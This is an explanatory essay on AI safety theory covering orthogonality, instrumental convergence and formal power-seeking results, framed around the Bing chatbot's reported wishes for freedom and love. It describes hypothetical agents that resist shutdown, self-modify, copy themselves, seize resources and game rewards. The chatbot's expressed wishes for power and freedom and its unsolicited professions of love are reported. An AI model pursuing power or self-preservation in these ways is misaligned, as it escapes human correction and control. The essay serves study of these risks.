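# Would a superintelligent agent still want power, freedom or companionship?

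## What it means for a goal to persist

People want power, freedom and company. Whether a machine far more intelligent than any human would want them too is a question for philosophy and for AI safety, the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm and how to prevent it. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose (2023) described a two-hour conversation that February with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. He received messages expressing a wish to be free, independent and powerful, and later messages expressing love for him. If the chatbot really had those wants, and its intelligence then grew enormously, which of them would it still have?

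Nobody can answer that as it stands. "Want" is ambiguous, and "still have" is worse.

### Ends, means and numbers

An agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing actions based on what it expects them to bring about. A superintelligent agent far exceeds humans in prediction, planning and the choice of means. This is close to the usage of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) takes intelligence to be roughly skill at means-ends reasoning and does not include any sensitivity to what is objectively worth wanting.

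A superintelligent agent can want things without feeling anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire notes that a person who wants tea tends to act, feel and think in certain ways. For example, she puts the kettle on, and she feels the urge for tea if it is slow in coming. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes a simpler account, on which a desire is whatever works together with belief to produce action, whether or not any particular feeling comes with it. This account is enough for most questions about power and freedom, which concern what the agent would do. It is less clearly enough for companionship, since part of what people want from friends is a feeling.

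A final goal, which many writers call a "terminal goal", is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to achieve another goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of plastic, which people manufacture because it is useful and not because they love making it. In the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, someone who wants chocolate pockets their car keys to drive to the supermarket, then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. They take the keys back out because they no longer want them, but they still want chocolate and look for another way to get it.

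Decision theorists put this in numbers. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

Here A is the act, P the probability and U the utility function. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the act with the highest sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry while carrying the umbrella, and 0 to getting wet, and puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker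 wants the umbrella.

That want can disappear in two ways. In the second row of the table, a better forecast lowers the chance of rain. In the third, the forecast stays the same but the utilities change.

| Chance of rain | U(dry, hands free) | U(dry, carrying) | U(wet) | EU of taking it | EU of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4.4 |

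In both new cases, a neighbour at the window sees the walker set out without an umbrella. The better forecast leaves what the walker cares about for its own sake unchanged, but the new utilities alter it. That change is easy to miss because the walker still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, and only the strengths of the preferences differ.

An agent's utility function defines its final goals. Its instrumental goals follow from its beliefs about what will achieve those final goals, so they change whenever those beliefs change. Greater intelligence makes the beliefs more accurate. Whether it also changes the final goals is the subject of the orthogonality thesis, which is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

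The theory doesn't require utilities to be selfish. Someone can prefer to die rather than let a child die, and a utility function can include the company of other people as easily as dry clothes. The theory is still an idealisation, and it often fails to describe human choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing account of instrumental rationality but lists four major challenges to it, including risk-aversion and goods that can't easily be compared on one scale. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* sets out an argument that advanced AI systems would behave as if they maximised expected utility. An agent could do that without storing a list of utilities anywhere. The difference between ends and means doesn't depend on the full theory anyway, since it applied to the person with the car keys, who had no numbers in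 mind.

### Three routes by which a want can arrive

Bostrom names three ways to predict a superintelligent agent's motives, and each also describes how such an agent could come to want power or company.

One way to predict an agent's goals is to look at its design. If its designers are competent enough to give it a goal that it stably pursues, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. A government might commission a system whose final goal is to keep control of a territory. A firm that sells artificial companions might build one whose final goal is to be with its owner. In both cases people chose the goal, so we wouldn't need a theory of machine psychology to explain why the system has it.

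A goal can also persist through inheritance. Bostrom considers a mind that engineers create directly from a human template, as in whole brain emulation, which makes a faithful software copy of a particular person's brain. A copy of an ambitious or lonely person would presumably start out with the same ambition or loneliness, and some of those motives might last even after engineers had enhanced the copy to superintelligence. Bostrom cautions that copying the brain, or later running and enhancing the copy, could easily corrupt its goals.

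The remaining way doesn't require knowing the agent's final goals. Some things are useful for so many goals that many different agents would have reason to seek them, a claim called instrumental convergence. Power is the obvious candidate. Companionship is harder to derive this way, though an agent that has to deal with others of similar strength may need partners who trust it. Bostrom suggests that such an agent might even adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let the others verify that it had done so. The agent would then have reasoned its way to a tie with other minds, though one well short of friendship.

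If the Bing chatbot had wants at all, they most resemble inherited goals, in a looser sense than Bostrom's. Its makers trained it on an enormous quantity of human writing rather than copying anyone's brain, and Roose wondered whether it was drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. To cover such cases, this report counts a goal as inherited if an agent has it because of what the agent was copied from or trained on, and not because it reached the goal by reasoning.

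The evidence that the chatbot had any goal of its own is uneven, and it is weaker for the wish for freedom. Earlier in the conversation, the chatbot had denied wanting to change any of its rules. Roose then brought up Carl Jung's notion of a "shadow self", the part of the psyche that people hide. He suggested that the chatbot's shadow self might wish to change its rules, and asked it to be as unfiltered as possible. When the chatbot expressed the wish, it added that this was "not the real me". The wish looks much more like compliance with a request than a suppressed longing.

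The chatbot's professions of love came unprompted, after about an hour, and survived changes of subject. When Roose asked for help buying a garden rake, it gave sensible advice and some links, then went back to asking for his love. We would expect a system with a goal to return to it after an interruption, but we would expect the same of a text predictor continuing an hour of romantic melodrama, and we can't tell from the transcript which this was. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know why it had happened. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* then announced a limit of five exchanges per session, explaining that very long sessions can confuse the model. The context would be cleared after each session, so a want that existed only in the text of one conversation would end with it.

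### Five fates of a goal

Five things can happen to a more durable want as the agent becomes more capable or its situation changes. The want can remain as an end, return as a means to something else, become inactive because the agent has what it wanted, change, or lose its object. These outcomes are easiest to tell apart in a person.

Ruth, a hypothetical thirty-year-old, wants money, independence and friends. She rents a room, works for a manager she dislikes and knows hardly anybody in her city.

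Twenty years later she still wants friends for their own sake. We can check this by imagining that friends had no other use to her, such as bringing her work or helping her when she was ill. If she would still want them, she has *kept the goal as an end*.

Her desire for money followed a different course. At thirty she liked simply having it, and used to look at her bank balance before going to sleep. That pleasure faded in her late thirties, and for some years she hardly cared what she earned. Then her brother fell ill and needed expensive treatment, and she began to earn and save as hard as she ever had. Her bank records would show only that the deposits had resumed, but she has *derived the goal afresh as a means*, and it now depends on her brother's need for the money. If a public hospital offers him the same treatment for free, she can drop the goal, as with the car keys.

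Her goal of independence is *satisfied and idle*. She owns a small house, works for herself and goes for months without thinking about being her own boss. She still has the goal, although it would be easy to think she had lost it. When a larger firm offers to buy her business at a very good price and keep her on as an employee, she refuses.

Ruth stops checking that she owns her house because she has other things to do, but a superintelligent agent's goals might not go idle so readily. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check raises the expected utility by a little less than the last, but if checking has no downside and no other act has a higher expected utility, the agent keeps checking.

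A goal can also change. Bostrom gives the example of a person who doesn't care much for children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value that child for its own sake. If Ruth had done this at thirty-five, her wish to answer to nobody might have become a wish to take orders from nobody outside her household. The desire for money can change in a way Mill described in *Utilitarianism*. People first want money for what it buys, then come to want it for itself. Their desire to have it is often stronger than their desire to spend it, and keeps growing as the desires it used to serve fall away. Mill thought the same was true of power and fame.

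Mill's observation that misers come to want money for its own sake is hard to reconcile with a strict separation of means and ends. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that a well-functioning mind keeps instrumental goals only as long as they are useful. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* presents a formal scheme in which the two are different types of thing, and an agent cannot convert one into the other by habit. Either the miser's mind is working badly, or minds that acquire their goals by experience do not keep means and ends separate.

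Lastly, a goal can be *left without an object*. For years Ruth has exchanged letters with a woman abroad whom she has never met and hopes one day to live near. The woman turns out to be a swindler's invention. This differs from a friend moving away or losing interest, because no possible event would now count as Ruth getting what she wanted. The same can happen with money if her country abandons its currency, because the notes in her drawer are still there but are no longer money.

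How much the discovery damages her goal depends on what the goal was. If she wanted company, other people can still provide it, but nobody can if she wanted that woman's company. If she wanted only the feeling of having a friend, she had it until she found out. The same essay makes this distinction with the example of a mother who wants her son to be well, which is a different goal from wanting to believe that he is. Such cases may be common for a mind that learns much more about the world than its makers knew. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent that changes its ontology, its inventory of what kinds of things exist, might have to translate its goals into the new terms. Some goals may have no counterpart in those terms.

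### Why the answer varies

Whether a goal that designers put in would persist is mostly an engineering question. It depends on whether they put in the goal they meant to and whether the agent keeps it while becoming more capable. Bostrom's prediction from design assumes that they succeeded. For an inherited goal, persistence depends on how copying, training and enhancement affect a motive that first formed in a weaker mind.

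An agent works out a convergent instrumental goal afresh from its current situation, so its history hardly matters. Whether the goal persists depends on the agent's surroundings: what is useful there, what the agent would give up to get it, and who else is present. Bostrom expects this kind of prediction to work better for more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to recognise their true instrumental reasons. They should also be quicker to notice when a reason no longer applies.

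An agent can want the same thing both as an end and as a means. The copied politician inherits a desire for power as an end, and in most situations power is also useful to it. Enhancement could remove the ambition and leave the behaviour almost unchanged. Or power could stop being useful while the ambition remained, and the agent would keep making sacrifices for power that got it nothing further. An observer could not tell whether an agent still had the ambition until power became useless or required sacrifices. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar point about survival. A coffee-fetching robot with no survival instinct will still try to avoid an oncoming truck, because it can't deliver coffee if it is destroyed. But if self-sacrifice were the best way to get the coffee delivered, it might die more readily than a human would.

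Whether a goal counts as persisting also depends on who is asking. Someone afraid of a power-seeking machine cares about what it does, so for them the desire for power has persisted even if the machine stopped wanting power as an end and later came to want it as a means. A widow who asks whether the emulation of her husband still loves her would say that his affection had not persisted if it had lapsed as an end and returned because it was useful.

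People also disagree about whether idle goals persist, because the agent would defend them if something threatened them but otherwise shows no sign of having them. The agent might even delete an idle goal. Bostrom points out that it has an instrumental reason to remove part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of resources to store and will almost never affect a decision. Whether a changed goal counts as the same goal depends on how finely one describes it. The umbrella walker with new utilities still prefers being dry to being wet, but acts differently.

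The chatbot's declarations that it wanted freedom and that it loved a newspaper columnist should therefore be considered separately. An agent could completely lose an inherited wish for freedom and later find, by reasoning about its plans, that freedom was useful. Loving one particular columnist seems useful for few final goals.

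## Whether intelligence by itself settles what an agent wants

Suppose the Bing chatbot really had wanted power and love, and had then become far more intelligent than any human. Some people would expect it to outgrow these wants, as clever children outgrow the need to win every game. Others would expect any sufficiently clever mind to want to be in charge. Both groups assume that intelligence changes what an agent wants for its own sake.

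Bostrom's orthogonality thesis contradicts the assumption that intelligence determines what an agent wants. He writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He means that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. This is possible because a search for good plans can serve any goal. If a programmer reverses the scores that a chess program gives to winning and losing, the same search will look for ways to lose.

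Bostrom thinks people find it hard to accept that intelligence alone doesn't settle what an agent wants, because the only minds they know well are human ones, which are all very alike. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently thought of attractiveness as a property of the woman, and didn't ask why an alien would be attracted to her. Someone who finds friendship obviously worth having could make the same mistake by assuming a machine would want it too.

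The thesis has exceptions. Bostrom accepts that a very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to check. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining final goals.

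Desires for power, freedom and company pass both of Armstrong's tests. Humans already have them, so they can't be too complex for a mind to hold, and they needn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. A desire for the company of one's intellectual equals does refer to it, so that is a harder case. But Armstrong's claim is about which agents are possible, and he doesn't try to show that one agent's intelligence and goals can vary freely over time. Even if he proved that a superintelligent agent could be lonely, a particular lonely machine might not stay lonely as it became more intelligent.

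### Intelligent without being reasonable

Bostrom writes "intelligence" rather than "rationality" because some philosophers expect more of a rational person than skill at means-ends reasoning. His test case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anybody, but when he plans ahead, he prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day.

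Suppose a man doesn't care about pain he will feel on any future Tuesday, and he needs an operation. A clinic can do it next Wednesday with an anaesthetic, leaving him only slightly sore, or next Tuesday without one. He books the Tuesday. If he is clever, he foresees that he will try to cancel that morning, so he pays a large deposit and asks a strong friend to drive him there. A cleverer man with the same preferences would be better at making sure he went through with it.

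Parfit considered this indifference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because he needs only the weaker claim that the man isn't necessarily unintelligent. He adds that an agent could reason flawlessly about how to achieve its goals and still lack some other faculty needed for full rationality or a full grasp of morality.

This defence works, but the more narrowly we define intelligence as skill at getting what one wants, the less surprising it is that this skill doesn't determine what one wants. It also becomes less obvious that a machine that outdoes humans at nearly everything would have only that skill.

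Further support for the thesis comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. A woman who believes her lonely neighbour would enjoy a visit won't go unless she also wants him to be happy, or wants something else that a visit would bring. If Hume was right, an agent could know everything about friendship and still not want a friend.

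Hume's theory is controversial, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it. Even if beliefs can motivate people by themselves, a strong enough desire could outweigh them. Someone who feels a duty to visit a neighbour may still stay at home to finish a novel. An agent might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring any beliefs that could motivate it. Or engineers might build an effective system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. The first of these replies seems the safest, since people often act against their own judgement. The second needs an explanation of how an agent could exceed us in most kinds of knowledge but lack every belief that could motivate it.

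### Whether moral knowledge would change its goals

Some philosophers have suggested that a superintelligent agent would discover what is right and then want to do it. The argument has three premises:

1. There are objective moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks about them (moral realism).
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).

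If all this is true, and the motivation is strong enough to override an agent's other goals, then intelligence does constrain final goals, and a wish to dominate others would presumably give way. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it holds, but concedes that if it did, it would defeat most of his argument that machines would keep their goals.

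An agent that followed the true morality wouldn't necessarily be modest or fond of us. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) about what would follow if that morality called for maximizing pleasure. The agent would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever produced pleasure most efficiently. It would need enormous power to do this, even if it didn't value power for its own sake.

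Not many specialists seem to accept all the premises. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which, among those who work on the nature of morality, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41.18% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism, in which case the true share is lower. Many internalists also limit their claim to agents who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligent agent might be neither.

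Dung's main reply grants internalism in its strongest form. He describes an amoralist, a person who understands moral theory very well but doesn't care. She might be a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say she isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she uses "ought" to mean only what others call obligatory. Dung remarks that it would be no comfort if internalists could say the same about a superintelligent agent that announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone.

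A defender of the argument could answer that the professor has failed to understand something that a superintelligent agent would understand. But this answer makes caring part of moral understanding, and it is then unclear whether better prediction and planning would produce that understanding. The premise that intelligence leads to moral knowledge is most plausible if such knowledge is something one could show in an exam, whereas the premise that moral knowledge motivates is most plausible if it involves more than that.

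The human evidence is also disputed. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists and intellectuals supported Nazi Germany. Armstrong lists figures ranging from humanitarians such as Darwin to scientists he considers evil, including the physicist Philipp Lenard and Shirō Ishii. Neither uses a controlled sample, and even a strong correlation between intelligence and morality in humans might reflect upbringing, since children learn facts and morals from the same parents and teachers.

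Dung discusses a more specific mechanism from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, moral ability might come with general intelligence by default and be hard to remove without damage. Dung replies that being able to tell right from wrong is different from wanting to act on it.

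Dung also appeals to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a reward its designers specify. Designers can choose almost any reward and train a system to be very good at obtaining it. Some game-playing systems have learned to go in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as their designers wanted. This is good evidence that skill in a narrow task doesn't bring sensible goals. Dung leaves open whether designers would have the same freedom with a system that can handle a wide range of complex real-world problems, and whether his reasoning extends to systems trained in other ways.

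### Stepping back from a goal

People sometimes question their ambitions and give them up, and it would be odd if a machine that surpassed us at everything else couldn't do this too. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) use this thought to object to the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. The argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it has to mean general intelligence, of the kind humans have, because an agent needs that to escape our control. The second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the skill of pursuing a given goal.

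Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding which battles are worth fighting. They also imagine a massively improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect such a machine to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think so far beyond the game would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

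Häggström answers that the machine could consider the idea that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, and reject it as false. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the killing has a utility of exactly zero if the number of wins stays the same. He argues that greater intelligence makes such an agent less likely to believe the idea, just as it makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

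Müller and Cannon could protest that they meant bad in itself, rather than bad for the machine's performance at Go. Häggström anticipates this and responds with the discussion of moral realism described above. Their objection therefore gives little independent reason to expect a superintelligent agent to abandon its ends. It does make it hard to believe that an agent could outwit humanity yet be unable to ask whether power is worth having. Häggström agrees that the agent could ask, but expects it to judge the answer by the goals it already has. An agent that wanted power above all would ask whether dropping that want would bring it more power, and the answer would usually be no.

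Totschnig (2020) thinks this picture gets goals wrong. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, he calls an agent fully autonomous if it decides its own goals, and argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world could do so. Part of his case concerns what goals mean. An agent told to maximise paperclips has to decide whether an object still counts as a paperclip once there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. Totschnig also asks what we would do with an old instruction that mentioned phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

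The same could happen to a wish for freedom. An agent might want to be free in the sense that its choices have no outside cause. As it studied its own construction, it would trace each choice back to its training and inputs. It could conclude that nothing is free, or that freedom must have meant something else, such as acting without interference. More intelligence would then have changed what the agent pursues, and Totschnig seems right that its makers could not have predicted the result. But this gives no reason to expect different agents to settle on the same goal, or on a kinder one.

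Totschnig also argues that a general intelligence would know that a goal is valid only because of some value it serves, and that a goal without such a basis is irrelevant. He concludes that it would adopt only the goals that its own values supported. This assumes that a goal moves an agent only as long as the agent thinks it justified. Some human ambitions work like that, but many wants don't. Hardly anyone, for example, wants to breathe because they have found a value that breathing serves. The Ethics Blog (2022) makes a related complaint, that Totschnig himself projects a human self-image onto AI, in this case that of a person who critically reconsiders their aims.

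Häggström had met a similar challenge from the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did switch, its original goal must have been to maximise paperclips only until it found a worthier goal. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. The reply is also little help in predicting what an agent will want, because whatever the agent ends up wanting, we could say afterwards that its original goal had included a clause about it.

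Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, shows how engineers might build such a clause. A low-level goal of making paperclips could sit beneath a higher-level goal of serving humanity. Once there were enough paperclips, the machine would use the higher-level goal to choose something else to make. To an observer, it would seem to change its aims quite freely, yet its highest goal would stay fixed. The chatbot's supposed love of freedom could have been a goal at either level, though we would expect reflection to remove it much more easily from the lower one.

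### Whether a mind must care about itself

In *The Value Alignment Problem*, Bruiger (2021) rejects the view of Totschnig's opponents that intelligence is a tool one could attach to any goal. He says such a tool exists only as a human idealisation. The intelligence we know belongs to living things, which have a stake in surviving, and he regards it as a relation to a world full of other intelligent beings. In this sense, "A is more intelligent than B" means that A has more power over B than B has over A.

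Under that definition, a superintelligent agent would have power over humans simply by being superintelligent, but it wouldn't follow that the agent wanted power. Parents of small children, for example, have a great deal of power over them and often wish they had less.

Bruiger counts as true agents only systems that produce, maintain and define themselves, as organisms do, and he says that such a system's only final goal is its own existence. A chess computer has no goals apart from its programmers' and wouldn't protect itself unless someone instructed it to. If Bruiger is right, a superintelligent machine would either have no wants of its own or want to go on existing for its own sake. In the second case, resources and power would serve its upkeep, and company would presumably matter only if it helped with that.

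People are a problem for this theory, because they are the agents we know best and some of them knowingly die for a cause. Bruiger accepts that humans pursue goals contrary to their survival, but treats independence from biology as an ideal they only partly achieve. Even so, existence is not their only final goal.

Armstrong uses a much looser test for what counts as a goal. An agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so one that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has making ice cream as one of its goals. A machine could pass this test without maintaining itself at all. Armstrong and Bruiger disagree partly about how to define a goal, but also about whether the ice cream machine would resist being switched off if nobody had told it to resist.

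### From possible goals to likely ones

Superintelligence might also be compatible with some lasting goals but not others. Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an agent's final goal as a point that moves through a space of possible goals as the agent revises it. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. There could also be an intermediate number of resting places, each surrounded by a region from which goals drift towards it. A wish for power might lie at one of these resting places, or on the way to another.

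Armstrong thinks it very unlikely that all the superintelligent agents humans could build would converge on a small set of goals. Whoever built one would have some goal in mind and would try to keep the machine from drifting from it. For the agents to converge, nearly all builders would have to fail at this, even if they knew about the danger and took precautions.

Armstrong also describes a way to build a counterexample. Suppose engineers build an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. They connect it to a less intelligent agent with some goal, which asks the oracle what each available action would lead to and picks the one that best serves its goal. Together they form a superintelligent system with the less intelligent agent's goal. That agent could be a software copy of a lonely person. It would ask which of its plans was most likely to bring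 it a friend, and the oracle's answers would make it extremely good at looking for one. To rule this out, one would have to claim that nobody could build an oracle, or that anyone who wanted company would somehow be unable to get its predictions. Armstrong concedes that his arguments do less to exclude the weaker possibility that a superintelligent agent could not have some types of goal.

All of this concerns what could exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an online essay, makes the charge that people who worry about AI defend this modest claim and then rely on a stronger one, which leads them to overestimate the chance of a hostile machine. The distinction matters whatever one thinks of the charge. People of any age can like any kind of music, but age is still a useful guide to what somebody plays in the car. In the same way, every combination of intelligence and final goal could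 be possible while

P(wants power as an end, given superintelligent)

was 0.01, or 0.99. The orthogonality thesis doesn't give us that number, which would depend on how people make such agents and what they make them from. Bostrom himself notes that a combination can be logically possible and still be hard to build.

Someone who planned to enhance a copy of a lonely or domineering person therefore couldn't rely on intelligence to remove the loneliness or ambition. A firm also couldn't assume that a machine with no interest in people would start to want friends or freedom once it was intelligent enough. These predictions concern what an agent wants for its own sake, but intelligence has a much more direct effect on what it wants as a means to other goals, including power.

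## Power as a means to most goals

A robot whose only goal is to play chess has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play while it is off. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could follow it, but that adults at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object.

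### From a chess robot to a list of goals

Omohundro's March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), begins with self-improvement. A chess-playing robot that can rewrite its own software has a strong reason to improve its play, since one improvement helps in every later game. It would make such changes carefully, because a mistake could change its goal.

A superintelligent agent would look for inconsistencies in its preferences. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles. Natural selection and economic competition remove only the weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting, but a machine that examined its own design could look for every weakness. Omohundro expects it to end up maximising expected utility. It would also protect itself and acquire space, time, matter and free energy, which help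 with almost any goal. Omohundro says that unless its designers are very careful, it will break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources.

The step about inconsistency is open to doubt. Bostrom points out that an agent that never bets, or never meets a clever bookmaker, may lose little by having incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of making them coherent. But the robot has a reason to keep itself running as long as it wants to play future games and foresees that it can't play them while it is off, even if its preferences aren't perfectly consistent.

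Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Counteracting them may be hard. If designers gave the robot a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build another machine to run the improved code. Bostrom finds the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return keeps people out of trouble that would interfere with many of their goals, but nobody would normally say that humans have a drive to do it.

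Bostrom's own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, has two parts. The first is that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. The second, which he infers from the first, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. He proposes five of these instrumental goals and gives exceptions to each. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad disputes that the second part follows from the first.

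| Goal | Why it helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | An exact copy could do the work instead |
| Goal-content integrity | A future self with the same final goals will pursue them | Others will deal with the agent only if it changes its goals |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | The agent has reliable expert advice, or thinking costs too much |
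| Technological perfection | Better tools produce more from the same inputs | Development costs more than the tool is worth |
| Resource acquisition | Matter and energy serve almost any project | Competitors already hold everything within reach |

Bostrom uses the sea squirt as an example of an animal that can do without some of its intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock. It then attaches itself there permanently and digests part of its brain.

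A goal doesn't belong on the list merely because pursuing it is better than doing nothing, because there may be a better option. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, gives the example of a traveller who could reach San Francisco by paying $20,000 for a plane ticket, but could also buy one from someone else for $400. Very general claims are therefore safer than specific ones. We can be fairly confident that a superintelligent agent would want resources, but much less confident that it would get them by a particular method, such as mining with pickaxes.

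Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that neither Omohundro's paper nor Bostrom's makes much explicit use of the concept of power. But survival, knowledge and resources all let an agent do more, so many later writers treat them as forms of power. To state exactly that power is a means to most goals, we have to define both "power" and "most goals". One proposal, on Arbital, is to take the computer programs of 20 to 1,000 bits that specify workable utility functions, and to call a strategy convergent if an agent would favour it under at least 90 per cent of them. That share is judged by intuition, however, and the mathematical work needs something we can calculate.

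### Measuring power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and give a formula for it. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts one step at a time. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, such as the rooms of a building. In each state it picks an action, which moves it to another state or keeps it where it is, and chance sometimes affects the result. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state.

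A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives as a reward at each step it spends there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step from now counts for 0.9 of its full value, and a reward two steps from now counts for 0.81.

Turner and colleagues keep the building fixed and vary the rewards. For a reward function R, they write V*_R(s, γ) for the discounted total that the best possible policy would collect, starting from state s. They then average over the reward functions the agent might have:

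POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions, weighted by how likely each one is. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction at the front scales the long-run total to the size of a single reward. If γ is 0.9 and the best policy is to walk into a room with a reward of 0.8 and stay there, the discounted later rewards are 0.72, 0.648 and so on, which add up to 7.2. Multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.8 again.

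Now suppose each room's reward is drawn independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. In a room with no exits, the agent can collect only that room's reward, which is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. If it can either stay or move to another room for good, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. If it has to come back after each step in the other room, its power is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because it can spend only every other step there.

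The formula seems to imply that you have the power to win the lottery, because some policy would have you choose the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of power that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, an agent could end up in any of five states, but it can reach two of them only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards and the same surroundings, the agent's power is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it has learned how to reach the three easy states, and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five. By this measure, a superintelligent agent could have more power than a human in the same position, even before taking anything from anyone.

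### Why more options usually win

These figures depend on which rewards we consider likely. If we were sure that an agent wanted only to be in the room with no exits, that room would have the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by taking any reward function and considering every way of rearranging its numbers among the states.

A robot stands between two doors. The left door leads to a passage that ends in room A. The right door leads to a hall, where the robot can choose between room B and room C. It will stay permanently in whichever room it enters. The rooms have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and we can ignore any rewards in the passage and the hall. Room A has the reward of 3 in two of the six possible orders, and in those the passage has more power. In the other four, the hall does. The orders that favour the passage can't outnumber those that favour the hall,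 because swapping the rewards of A and B turns each order that favours the passage into a different one that favours the hall.

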